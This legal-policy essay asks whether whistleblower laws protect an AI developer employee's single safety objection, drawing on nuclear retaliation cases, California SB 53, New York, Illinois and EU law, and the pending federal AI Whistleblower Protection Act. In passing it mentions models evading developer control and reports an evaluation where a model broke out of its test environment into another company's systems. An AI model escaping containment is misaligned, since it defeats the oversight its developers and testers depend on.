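# Whistleblower protection for AI developer employees: does one safety objection count, or only sustained concerns?

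## What an employee must prove in a retaliation case

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing or danger. In the United States they are a patchwork of statutes, most written for one industry, and each defines the speech or conduct it covers, which lawyers call protected activity. An employee whose speech or conduct falls outside a statute's definition has no claim under that statute, even if the employer admits it was the reason for the dismissal.

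Employees of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may come to think that a product or a decision is unsafe. Some will object once, in a message or a meeting, while others will raise the issue again, take it to a second manager or write to the board. When legislators define protected activity in a whistleblower statute for this industry, they decide, intentionally or not, whether the law protects a single objection or only a sustained concern. Courts have dealt with this question most directly in nuclear power cases under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA), which also show how a retaliation claim works.

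Under the American doctrine of employment at will, either side may end the job at any time and for any reason, unless a statute, a contract or one of a few court-made exceptions forbids that reason. An unfair or mistaken dismissal is therefore usually lawful. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* records a 1991 decision about an employee whom Westinghouse had dismissed because it believed, in good faith, that he had assaulted a co-worker. The Secretary of Labor ruled that Westinghouse did not have to prove the assault. A dismissal based on a factual error violates the Energy Reorganization Act only if retaliation motivated it.

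### Four elements

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, looks for four things, according to its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act*. The employee must have engaged in protected activity, the employer must have known or suspected it, the employee must have suffered an adverse action such as dismissal or demotion, and the circumstances must suggest that the activity contributed to the adverse action.

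*Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984), a decision of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, illustrates all four elements. Robert Mackowiak was a quality control inspector at a nuclear plant under construction in Richland, Washington. In September 1981 he and his wife, also an inspector, met federal investigators from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at their home and described quality problems at the company. A few weeks later the company's quality assurance manager asked an NRC inspector whether Mackowiak was involved in the allegations, and the inspector confirmed it, which established the company's knowledge. On 22 October, the day the NRC held its exit interviews with company officials, the company gave Mackowiak a written warning about his attitude. It then moved him to a job he considered inferior, and in January 1982 it laid him off ahead of some inspectors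 with less seniority. The court counted the warning, transfer and layoff as adverse actions, and it treated the suspicious sequence of events as circumstantial evidence of the causal link. Talking to the NRC was plainly protected, but it was harder to decide whether his many complaints inside the company were protected too.

The dispute over whether one objection is enough concerns the first element, which determines whether the statute covers the employee at all. A claim that fails on this element is over, whatever the employer's motive. Repeated objections can be evidence for the other elements, since a manager who has heard a complaint five times can hardly deny knowing about it.

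The Fifth Circuit's *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984) is the clearest example of an employee who proved why he was fired and still lost. An administrative law judge had found that a contractor fired an inspector for filing safety reports, and that the other reasons it gave were pretexts. The court set aside the ruling in the inspector's favour because, in its view, the statute did not cover reports that stayed inside the company. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), a nuclear worker lost on the same element, protected activity, over what the court called a "single expression of a difference of opinion".

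### Who has to prove what

The original ERA provision had no rules on burdens of proof, so courts borrowed them from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a school board's refusal to renew a teacher's contract after he publicly criticised one of its policies. The employee had to show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer could then avoid liability by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Ninth Circuit thought it fair to put this burden on the employer because a company that acted partly from an illegal motive had made its motives hard to separate, and should bear the risk that they could not be separated.

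Congress replaced these rules in 1992. Under the current text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, a case runs as follows.

The employee files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 180 days of the adverse action. The complaint must make a prima facie showing, which means presenting enough to raise an inference that protected activity was a contributing factor. The employee does not have to prove this yet, but without the showing, the Department must dismiss the complaint and may not investigate. The employer can also stop an investigation at this stage by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the criminal standard of proof.

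If the case reaches a decision, the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, show it is more likely than not) that protected activity was a contributing factor. Under OSHA's definition, the activity qualifies if it influenced the employer's decision at all, alone or with other reasons. It need not be the main reason, and the employee need not show that they would have kept the job without it. In *Bobreski v. Givoo Consultants* (2014), excerpted in the *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Labor Department's appeals body, the Administrative Review Board, explained that the employee does not have to prove the employer's stated reason false, because an employer can have both lawful and unlawful reasons. The Board did require the judge to weigh all the evidence on causation together, including the employer's. One member disagreed and would have considered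 the employer's explanation only at the next step, where the employer has the heavier burden.

At that next step, the employer can avoid any order for relief by showing in its defence, again by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity. In *Stone & Webster v. Herman* (1997), also in the digest, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit called this "a tough standard, and not by accident", and cited a complaint in a House report that retaliation remained too common in parts of the nuclear industry.

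These burdens make the definition of protected activity more important. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for four reasons, the least of which is a remark about safety in one meeting. If the remark is protected, the company has violated the Act and needs strong proof to avoid paying compensation. Otherwise, the engineer has no case. The protected-activity element therefore does most of the filtering that a stricter causation test would do later, which partly explains why employers fight so hard over it.

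Legislatures don't have to set burdens this heavy. Under several environmental whistleblower statutes, the same Labor Department judges ask whether retaliation was a motivating factor, and the employer need prove its defence only by a preponderance of the evidence. A drafter worried about protecting single remarks could adjust the burdens and keep the definition broad.

### What the ERA protects

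The U.S. Code lists six kinds of protected act. An employer may not discharge or otherwise discriminate against an employee because the employee

- (A) notified the employer of an alleged violation of the ERA or of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954;
- (B) refused to engage in a practice that either Act makes unlawful, after identifying the illegality to the employer;
- (C) testified before Congress, or in a federal or state proceeding, about either Act;
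- (D) started a proceeding under either Act, or was about to;
- (E) testified in such a proceeding, or was about to;
- (F) assisted or participated in such a proceeding "or in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the two Acts, or was about to.

The list sets no minimum number of communications and doesn't require the employee to follow up, so one notice is enough to have "notified" the employer. Paragraphs (A) and (B) do require illegality, or at least an allegation of it. A worker who sees a danger but can't name a rule against it has to rely on the catch-all clause at the end of (F). OSHA tells its investigators to consider that clause when an act fits no other category but has a clear relationship to nuclear safety. One of its examples is a machinist at a company that made pumps, valves and seals for nuclear plants. He complained to colleagues in quality control that certain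 parts were prone to malfunction, and his complaints led to tests.

The tests found nothing wrong with the parts, but the employee can still be protected, because he or she needs only a reasonable belief. The employee must actually believe that there is a violation or hazard, and a reasonable person with the same training and experience must be able to believe it too. The second requirement makes the test stricter for experts. OSHA notes that an experienced employee who handles nuclear safety issues and routinely works with NRC inspectors may have to meet a higher standard than a less sophisticated colleague.

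An employee's belief must also remain reasonable as the employee learns new facts. In another of OSHA's examples, a worker at a nuclear plant sees dust on the site, hears that the night shift wore masks, asks for one, and refuses to carry on when the company denies it. The law protects that refusal if the worker's fear is sincere and reasonable. If the safety foreman then samples the air, finds no detectable contamination and explains the result, continuing to refuse is no longer protected unless the worker has reasonable grounds to doubt the test. The example concerns refusing work, which disrupts a firm more than speaking does. Still, it counts against the idea that persistence is what makes a concern deserve protection, because the worker's first objection had a stronger claim to protection than the later one, which needed new support.

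### How internal complaints got into the statute

Congress added paragraphs (A) to (C) in 1992. The 1978 provision contained what are now (D), (E) and (F), which mainly cover proceedings. It was uncertain whether a complaint to one's own manager counted, and the appeals courts split over the question in 1984.

Mackowiak's case came first. As part of his work, he had filed internal requests for information, including one about whether company staff had falsified records. The Ninth Circuit accepted the Secretary of Labor's view that the Act protected such complaints. It relied on *Phillips*, a 1974 decision that protected miners' internal complaints, because the nuclear provision was modelled on the mining one and served the same purpose. The court also reasoned that NRC regulations require companies to give inspectors authority and independence, so "in a real sense" everything an inspector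 does occurs in an NRC proceeding, and that inspectors cannot do their job if they fear dismissal for finding problems.

Six months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown & Root*. Charles Atchison inspected work at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. In the spring of 1982, he wrote up defective welds outside his assigned area, then defects in pipe restraints, and then complained in writing that the plant owner's inspectors lacked proper qualifications. A superior wrote that Atchison refused to limit the scope of his responsibility, and Brown & Root fired him.

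The court relied mostly on the statute's text. It read "action" in the phrase "any other action" to mean something like the formal proceedings listed just before it, because a general word at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the list. If "action" meant any conduct at all, the references to proceedings would be superfluous. The conference committee report on the 1978 bill also described the provision as covering people who took part in administrative or legal proceedings of the NRC. The Ninth Circuit had found support in mining law, but the Fifth Circuit drew the opposite conclusion, because Congress had expressly protected complaints to mine operators in 1977 and left such words out of the ERA a year later. *Phillips* weakens this last point, since it protected internal complaints three years before the mining statute had the express words.

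The Fifth Circuit also worried about consequences. The judges reasoned that if the Act protected everything an inspector did in the belief that it helped safety, it would have to protect the engineers and architects who design the plant in the same way, and eventually every employee, because they saw no principled place to stop. A nuclear company could then not discipline anyone over a disagreement that touched on safety, and most decisions in a nuclear company touch on safety. This is still the most serious argument against protecting every objection, and it applies equally to an AI developer, where nearly any technical decision about a model can be described as a safety decision.

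Neither outcome depended on how often the employee had spoken up. Atchison made three reports and lost. The court described Mackowiak as "very persistent in raising questions", but his protection did not depend on that persistence. The company treated much of it as the "attitude problem" that justified getting rid of him.

The Tenth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Congress settled the matter in October 1992 by adding paragraph (A). The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), a markup by staff of its administrative law judges, says the amendment ratified the position of the Secretary and several circuit courts and apparently resolved the dispute against the Fifth Circuit. The change applied only to claims filed on or after 24 October 1992,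 and people kept losing cases under the old text for years. According to the Fifth Circuit, a judge refused to consider a worker named Macktal's internal complaints against the same contractor, Brown & Root, and the Administrative Review Board dismissed his claim in January 1998 because it found no protected activity.

The amendment settled who an employee may complain to, but it did little about the Fifth Circuit's other worry, which was how to distinguish a safety complaint from an ordinary professional disagreement. Paragraph (A) covers notice of an alleged violation. Congress also kept the catch-all clause, without saying how much a concern must contain, or how far the employee must press it, to count as action that carries out the purposes of the Acts.

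### The same problem at an AI developer

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and named clear whistleblower protections among the instruments that could reduce it. When a company publishes little about how it tests its models, its employees may be the only people who know that a test was skipped. They can tell the regulator or the press, but the obvious first step is to tell a colleague or a manager, who can often fix the problem fastest. A law that protected only outside reports would leave employees exposed to retaliation for raising the problem internally, as the ERA did in the Fifth Circuit before 1992.

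An AI employee also has less law to cite than Mackowiak had. Detailed federal specifications governed the work he inspected, so a bad installation usually violated a rule. An engineer who tells her manager that the release date leaves three days for tests that need two weeks may be describing a real danger that breaks no rule. If so, she has alleged no violation under a clause like the ERA's paragraph (A). A catch-all clause could help her, but only if the statute has safety purposes that her objection would carry out, and recent AI statutes and bills differ on how much of this gap they close. If the manager replies that the team has considered the point, she lets it drop, and the company dismisses her a month later, her claim depends on whether that one objection was protected activity.

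## Which AI safety concerns current laws and bills protect

An engineer who objects once to a three-day testing window has a claim only if a statute covers her, the content of her message and the person she sent it to. Employees of AI developers have complained most about the rules on content. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

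California has passed a law for the companies that train the largest models, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. None of these measures requires an employee to raise a concern with her employer twice. But they differ considerably in which concerns they protect, and one condition in the federal bill could give a first report less protection than a second.

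The table compares them with two general state laws on which an AI employee may have to rely.

| Text | Who is covered | What may be reported | To whom | Required belief | Earlier report needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violation of SB 53's own rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee able to investigate or correct the issue | Reasonable cause | No |
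| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation | Government agency, a superior, or an employee able to investigate or correct the violation | Reasonable cause | No |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, many independent contractors | Violation of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Reasonable belief | Only before going to a public body, with exceptions |
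| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of listed EU law, including the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Internal channel, public authority, in some cases the public | Reasonable grounds to believe the information true | Only for some public disclosures |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violation of federal law connected with AI; security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI; failure to respond appropriately to a danger | Supervisor, colleague able to act, regulator, law enforcement, Congress | Reasonable belief | Not in express words |

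### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act forbids them to retaliate against covered employees for disclosures about danger or about violations.

The danger clause is narrow. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control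 of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Many serious concerns don't meet this standard. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An objection about children's safety on a consumer product would rarely satisfy the danger clause, because the harm builds up over many users and conversations rather than coming from a single incident of a listed kind.

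Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. That criticism is fair to the danger clause but overlooks the violation clause, which may matter more. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company might release a model without following its own safety protocol and break no law, and they suggested that lawmakers consider protecting more than reports of illegality. SB 53 addresses this case by making the breach illegal, at least where the protocol is part of the published framework.

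Whether the engineer with the three-day window is protected now depends largely on what her employer has published. If the company committed itself to two weeks of testing before a release, she is reporting a violation, and one message to her manager is enough. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, she has little to point to. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, even though the law is meant to increase transparency.

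SB 53 also covers few people. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Safety researchers and the security team probably qualify, but contractors probably don't, and neither does a data engineer who notices that someone has removed the failed runs from an evaluation. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered employees generally and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks.

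The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, supports the criticism that this is too few. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis of the federal bill written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley complained in 2010 that the Department of Labor had read the act so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed parent, and Congress had to amend the statute.

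Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers workers in every industry, including employees outside the definition. It protects reports of any violation of state or federal law, including SB 53, so the data engineer can rely on it if she reasonably believes the company has broken its framework. It applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which also helps evaluators.

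California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers a single complaint. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a bartender told a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, since the owner already knew whether he had paid her. The California Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows of it. An AI developer's employee therefore doesn't lose protection just because a colleague already raised the issue or a manager answers that the team has already considered it.

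California law does not protect employees without risk duties when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. If the danger is serious but not catastrophic and breaks no rule, the law does not protect any employee who reports it, including safety staff.

Three arguments support keeping the text this narrow. People responsible for risk have the training and access to judge it, so their reports are more likely to be sound. Frontier developers also hold information that could do harm if it spread, such as how a model helped with a weapon. And a general right to report "danger" would bring back the Fifth Circuit's worry in *Brown & Root* that almost any technical disagreement could become a legal claim. The secrecy argument is weak because it only justifies restricting who may receive a report, and SB 53 already protects disclosures only to officials and certain people inside the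 company. The expertise argument is better, but the reasonable-cause test already excludes badly informed reports case by case instead of by job title.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Because the company has to keep pursuing the matter after a single report, it would be strange to treat an employee's failure to follow up as a sign that the concern was trivial.

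An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, so the Act does not protect her if her fear is honest but unreasonable. Reporting anonymously can also make a later claim harder, because she must still show that the employer knew or suspected that the report was hers.

### New York and Illinois

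New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, imposes safety and transparency duties on frontier developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had no whistleblower clause. Employees in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which since 2022 has protected reports of any activity, policy or practice that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 sets no 50-victim minimum and has no list of model behaviours. An engineer in a New York office can object to the testing schedule without naming a rule if she can describe a danger specific enough to qualify.

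Section 740 is the only American text in the table that expressly requires an earlier report. An employee must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body. This requirement has several exceptions, including imminent and serious danger, or a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. It doesn't apply to an employee who speaks only to her supervisor, so a single internal objection is enough, but a single external report may not be.

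Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. A claimant there should check it for a retaliation clause but need not depend on finding one. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports, including those made to a supervisor, of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is now an exception too.

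### The European Union

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. A directive requires member states to pass national laws, so a worker in Dublin or Paris brings her claim under Irish or French law, and the details vary by country.

The directive protects reports of breaches of law, as section 1102.5 does, but it reaches further for two reasons. First, a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules, even if it is not strictly unlawful, and workers may report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to occur. Second, the AI Act imposes broad duties. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who thinks that three days are too few for adversarial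 testing can plausibly say that the company is about to break the law. The protection offered by a violation-based clause therefore depends largely on how much the law requires of the company. The same clause would protect much less under American federal law, which requires little of AI developers in particular.

Under the directive, the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it. She may report through her employer's internal channel or directly to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must normally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. One report is enough, but a casual objection may be less protected than under the American laws. The directive protects internal reports made through the channels and procedures it prescribes, and a remark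 to a line manager in a planning meeting may not qualify. National laws may give more protection.

A worker who tells the press or posts online is generally protected only if she first reported the breach, either directly to an authority or to her employer and then to an authority, and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed. She does not have to report first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

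### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Grassley). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass.

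Grassley then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports. Under that procedure, a single senator can block a bill by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking a string of unrelated bills this way in the chamber's last week before the election campaign, so the failed attempt is poor evidence of how many senators oppose the bill. The bill was still pending in early November, and if Congress doesn't enact it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

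Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026. It would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. Trahan's office said this would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the part on severe risks, now a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, to override only less stringent state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A broad override might displace SB 53, including its employee clause, but would be less likely to reach section 1102.5, which isn't about AI.

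The U.S. Senate bill protects more people than SB 53 and covers disclosures to more recipients. It covers former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and prohibits retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information to a listed recipient. Inside the company, the recipient must be a supervisor or someone who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. Sharing a concern with an ordinary teammate or a journalist would not qualify.

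Gitau and colleagues argue that outside evaluators, who test models under an agreement between their own organisation and the developer, would have no protection against the developer. The text supports this. An evaluator's own organisation could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting the developer to a regulator, because she is its employee, but the developer could still cut off her access.

### What "appropriately respond" adds

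The bill protects information about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An AI violation is either a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who is reporting neither a security vulnerability nor a breach of federal law can rely only on this last definition. A breach of California's SB 53 does not count as a violation, since the definition mentions only federal law.

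The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, and it sets a demanding standard by itself. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears these cases considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and said that a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not required a catastrophe. Still, a researcher who warns that a future model might escape human control could be denied protection because the harm seems too unlikely or too distant, before anyone considers how the company responded.

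Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. In their view, it would require an employee to establish both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so employees would wait years for courts to define one. An employer could also point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee was never protected.

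The objection is sound but somewhat overstated. The U.S. Senate bill also protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she needs reasonable grounds, not proof, for believing that the danger was real and that the response fell short. SB 53 and the New York law require only the first belief. She may be badly placed to judge the second, because a junior evaluator rarely sees what senior managers do with her findings. The cosmetic-response defence is weaker than Gitau and colleagues fear, since a court would normally judge her belief on what she knew when she spoke, and the company's later steps could not make it unreasonable.

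That same timing rule creates the worst problem for a first report. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and nobody else at the company knows. She tells her manager that afternoon, and he fires her on Tuesday to keep the release on schedule. When she spoke, the company had not failed to respond to anything, and she didn't believe that it had. Read literally, the bill doesn't protect her, because she reported a danger and not a failure. If the manager had ignored her for two weeks and she had written again, the bill would have covered her second message, because it would have described a failure. The clause would then in effect require sustained concern, although the bill never mentions repetition, and it would give the manager a reason to fire her right after her first report.

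Courts could avoid this result in several ways. The easiest applies when an employee objects to a decision, which is probably more common than reporting an unknown danger. The engineer who disputes the three-day testing window is objecting to how the company chose to handle a risk it knows about. The schedule is the company's response to that risk, and she says in her first message that it is inadequate. Even without SB 53, her company's own safety protocol would help her as evidence of what an appropriate response looks like.

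A court could also find a failure where the company should have known of the danger and didn't look, since the definition doesn't mention the company's knowledge. It could also read "information regarding" a violation broadly enough to cover the warning that a manager then ignored. That reading would protect the evaluator with the pathogen result, but judges who read statutes as the Fifth Circuit did in *Brown & Root* might well reject it. Supporters' statements about the bill's purpose favour the broader reading. One endorser in a press release from the Office of Senator Coons (2025) praised the bill for getting national security concerns to regulators "before they spiral into preventable harm", which is hard to do if protection starts only after a company has failed. But a press release carries little weight against the words of a statute.

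Reports to the government raise a similar difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk and told a government body. Under the bill, she would be in a good position if she had already warned her managers and they had not changed the test. If she had gone to the government first, she would need grounds to believe that the company was failing to deal with a risk she had never mentioned to it. The bill's list of recipients does not require employees to report internally first, but in cases like hers the definition comes close to requiring it. A report that thieves could copy the model itself would not face this difficulty, because the definition of a security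 vulnerability does not depend on how the company responds.

There is still a reasonable case for the phrase. Any sufficiently capable model may pose a substantial danger, and developers pay people to look for such dangers. Without the phrase, a tester's routine report of a serious flaw would be a protected disclosure even if her team fixed the flaw the same afternoon. If the company later dismissed her for poor work, she could point to dozens of such reports as possible contributing factors, and the company might need clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. The phrase limits protection to people who say that someone has handled a danger badly, which is what most people mean by whistleblowing. It also fits the rest of the bill, which refers to reporting to a person who can "terminate the misconduct", since a danger by itself is not misconduct. The phrase also gives companies a reason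 to deal with problems promptly.

These are real advantages, but the phrase is a clumsy way to get them because it excludes the evaluator's first alarming discovery along with the routine reports. SB 53 connects the danger to the company by requiring that the company's "activities" pose it, regardless of how the company then responds. The EU directive does contain a test of appropriate action, but it applies only to workers who want to go public after making an earlier report and giving the authority or employer a fixed period to act. It also makes an exception for imminent danger. The federal bill has no such period or exception, and it applies its test even to an employee who has told only her own manager.

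## When nuclear law protects a single objection

Unlike the federal AI bill, the Energy Reorganization Act has no test based on how the employer responded to a danger. When a nuclear worker can't name a broken rule, judges have had to decide how much the worker must say before the Act's catch-all clause applies. In 1995 a carpenter who raised "repeated concerns" won his case. In 1998 a technician who complained about one accident lost, and in 2016 a manager lost over what the court called a "single expression" of disagreement.

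None of the three rulings requires nuclear workers to repeat an objection to be protected. Both men who lost had spoken up on more than one day, but the judges found that their words were not linked closely enough to a safety problem. Lawyers call this link a nexus.

### A carpenter and his radioactive tools

The dispute in the Eleventh Circuit's *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995) began in the spring of 1987, during a refuelling shutdown at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida. Bechtel, the plant's maintenance contractor, assembled an extra crew of carpenters to work in the plant's radiation area. One of them, Roy Nichols, had worked for Bechtel outside that area for 31 months and had taken the radiation safety course five times.

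Earlier jobs had contaminated the crew's tools, so before a carpenter took his tools to a job, a radiation technician had to measure them and write the reading on a tag. Nichols believed the technician had to do this at the tool box. His foreman, John Wright, told him he could carry the tools to a technician in another building if nobody was at the checkpoint. Wright also said one protective bag was enough, though Nichols had learned to use two. The other workers disagreed about the right method, and even the technicians gave conflicting instructions.

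Nichols told Wright he thought the method was wrong, and he waited at the tool box for a technician despite Wright's instruction. He also complained to Wright's superior and spoke to the radiation staff, whose shift supervisor decided Nichols was right about where to measure the tools. Wright gave in, although he thought this caused too much delay, and told Nichols to bring such problems to him first, which Nichols reminded him he had done. When Bechtel asked Wright in April to pick one carpenter to lay off, Wright first named another man, then changed his mind the next day and named Nichols.

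The administrative law judge thought Nichols didn't know the procedures and had merely "wondered" about them, which the Act did not protect. The Secretary of Labor disagreed and called his questions "tantamount to a complaint that correct safety procedures were not being observed". The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Secretary. It accepted Bechtel's argument that general inquiries about safety have no protection, but found that Nichols had raised "particular, repeated concerns" about how the crew handled contaminated tools. He recovered only a month's pay, because Bechtel laid off the whole crew within 30 days of his dismissal.

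The word "repeated" accurately describes what Nichols did, but the court's legal reasoning doesn't depend on it. The judges agreed with the Secretary that questioning a supervisor's instructions on safety procedures amounts to a complaint, and an employee can do that in one conversation. The Administrative Review Board has understood the case this way. According to the Department of Labor's digest, it later cited the Secretary's ruling as one that protected an employee for verbally questioning his foreman, without mentioning that he had also gone to the foreman's superior.

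The Eleventh Circuit also had a practical reason for protecting internal complaints. Otherwise, an employer could fire a worker for complaining before the worker had a chance to go to a government agency. The same reasoning counts against requiring repeated objections, because if the Act protected only a second objection, a foreman could legally fire a carpenter after the first.

### One contamination accident

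Gregory Sprague started work at a nuclear plant in Michigan on 11 March 1992. The contractor American Nuclear Resources (ANR) had hired him to help keep objects from falling into the reactor cavity. Eight days later, radiation protection (RP) workers who did not work for ANR waited too long to spray the cavity walls, and radioactive particles contaminated him. He complained to his supervisor, Georgina Emanuel, about "the stupid RP's not knowing what they were doing".

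The next day Sprague had a body scan for radiation that took two hours instead of the usual two minutes and gave abnormally high results. He asked for a copy, and the radiation workers gave him a report with the same information in a more readable form. Emanuel decided that day to dismiss him. ANR said the reason was his abrasive manner, but an administrative law judge and the Secretary of Labor both found that ANR had dismissed him for raising safety questions.

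The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the Labor Department's decision. In *American Nuclear Resources Inc v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Siler (1998) wrote that an employee's acts must "implicate safety definitively and specifically" to count as a protected safety report. He cited *Bechtel* for this rule, but the Eleventh Circuit's discussion of protected activity in that case does not contain the phrase. It only distinguishes particular concerns from general inquiries. "Definitively and specifically" became the usual formula in nuclear cases, and the Labor Department later borrowed it for securities fraud cases, where it did not last.

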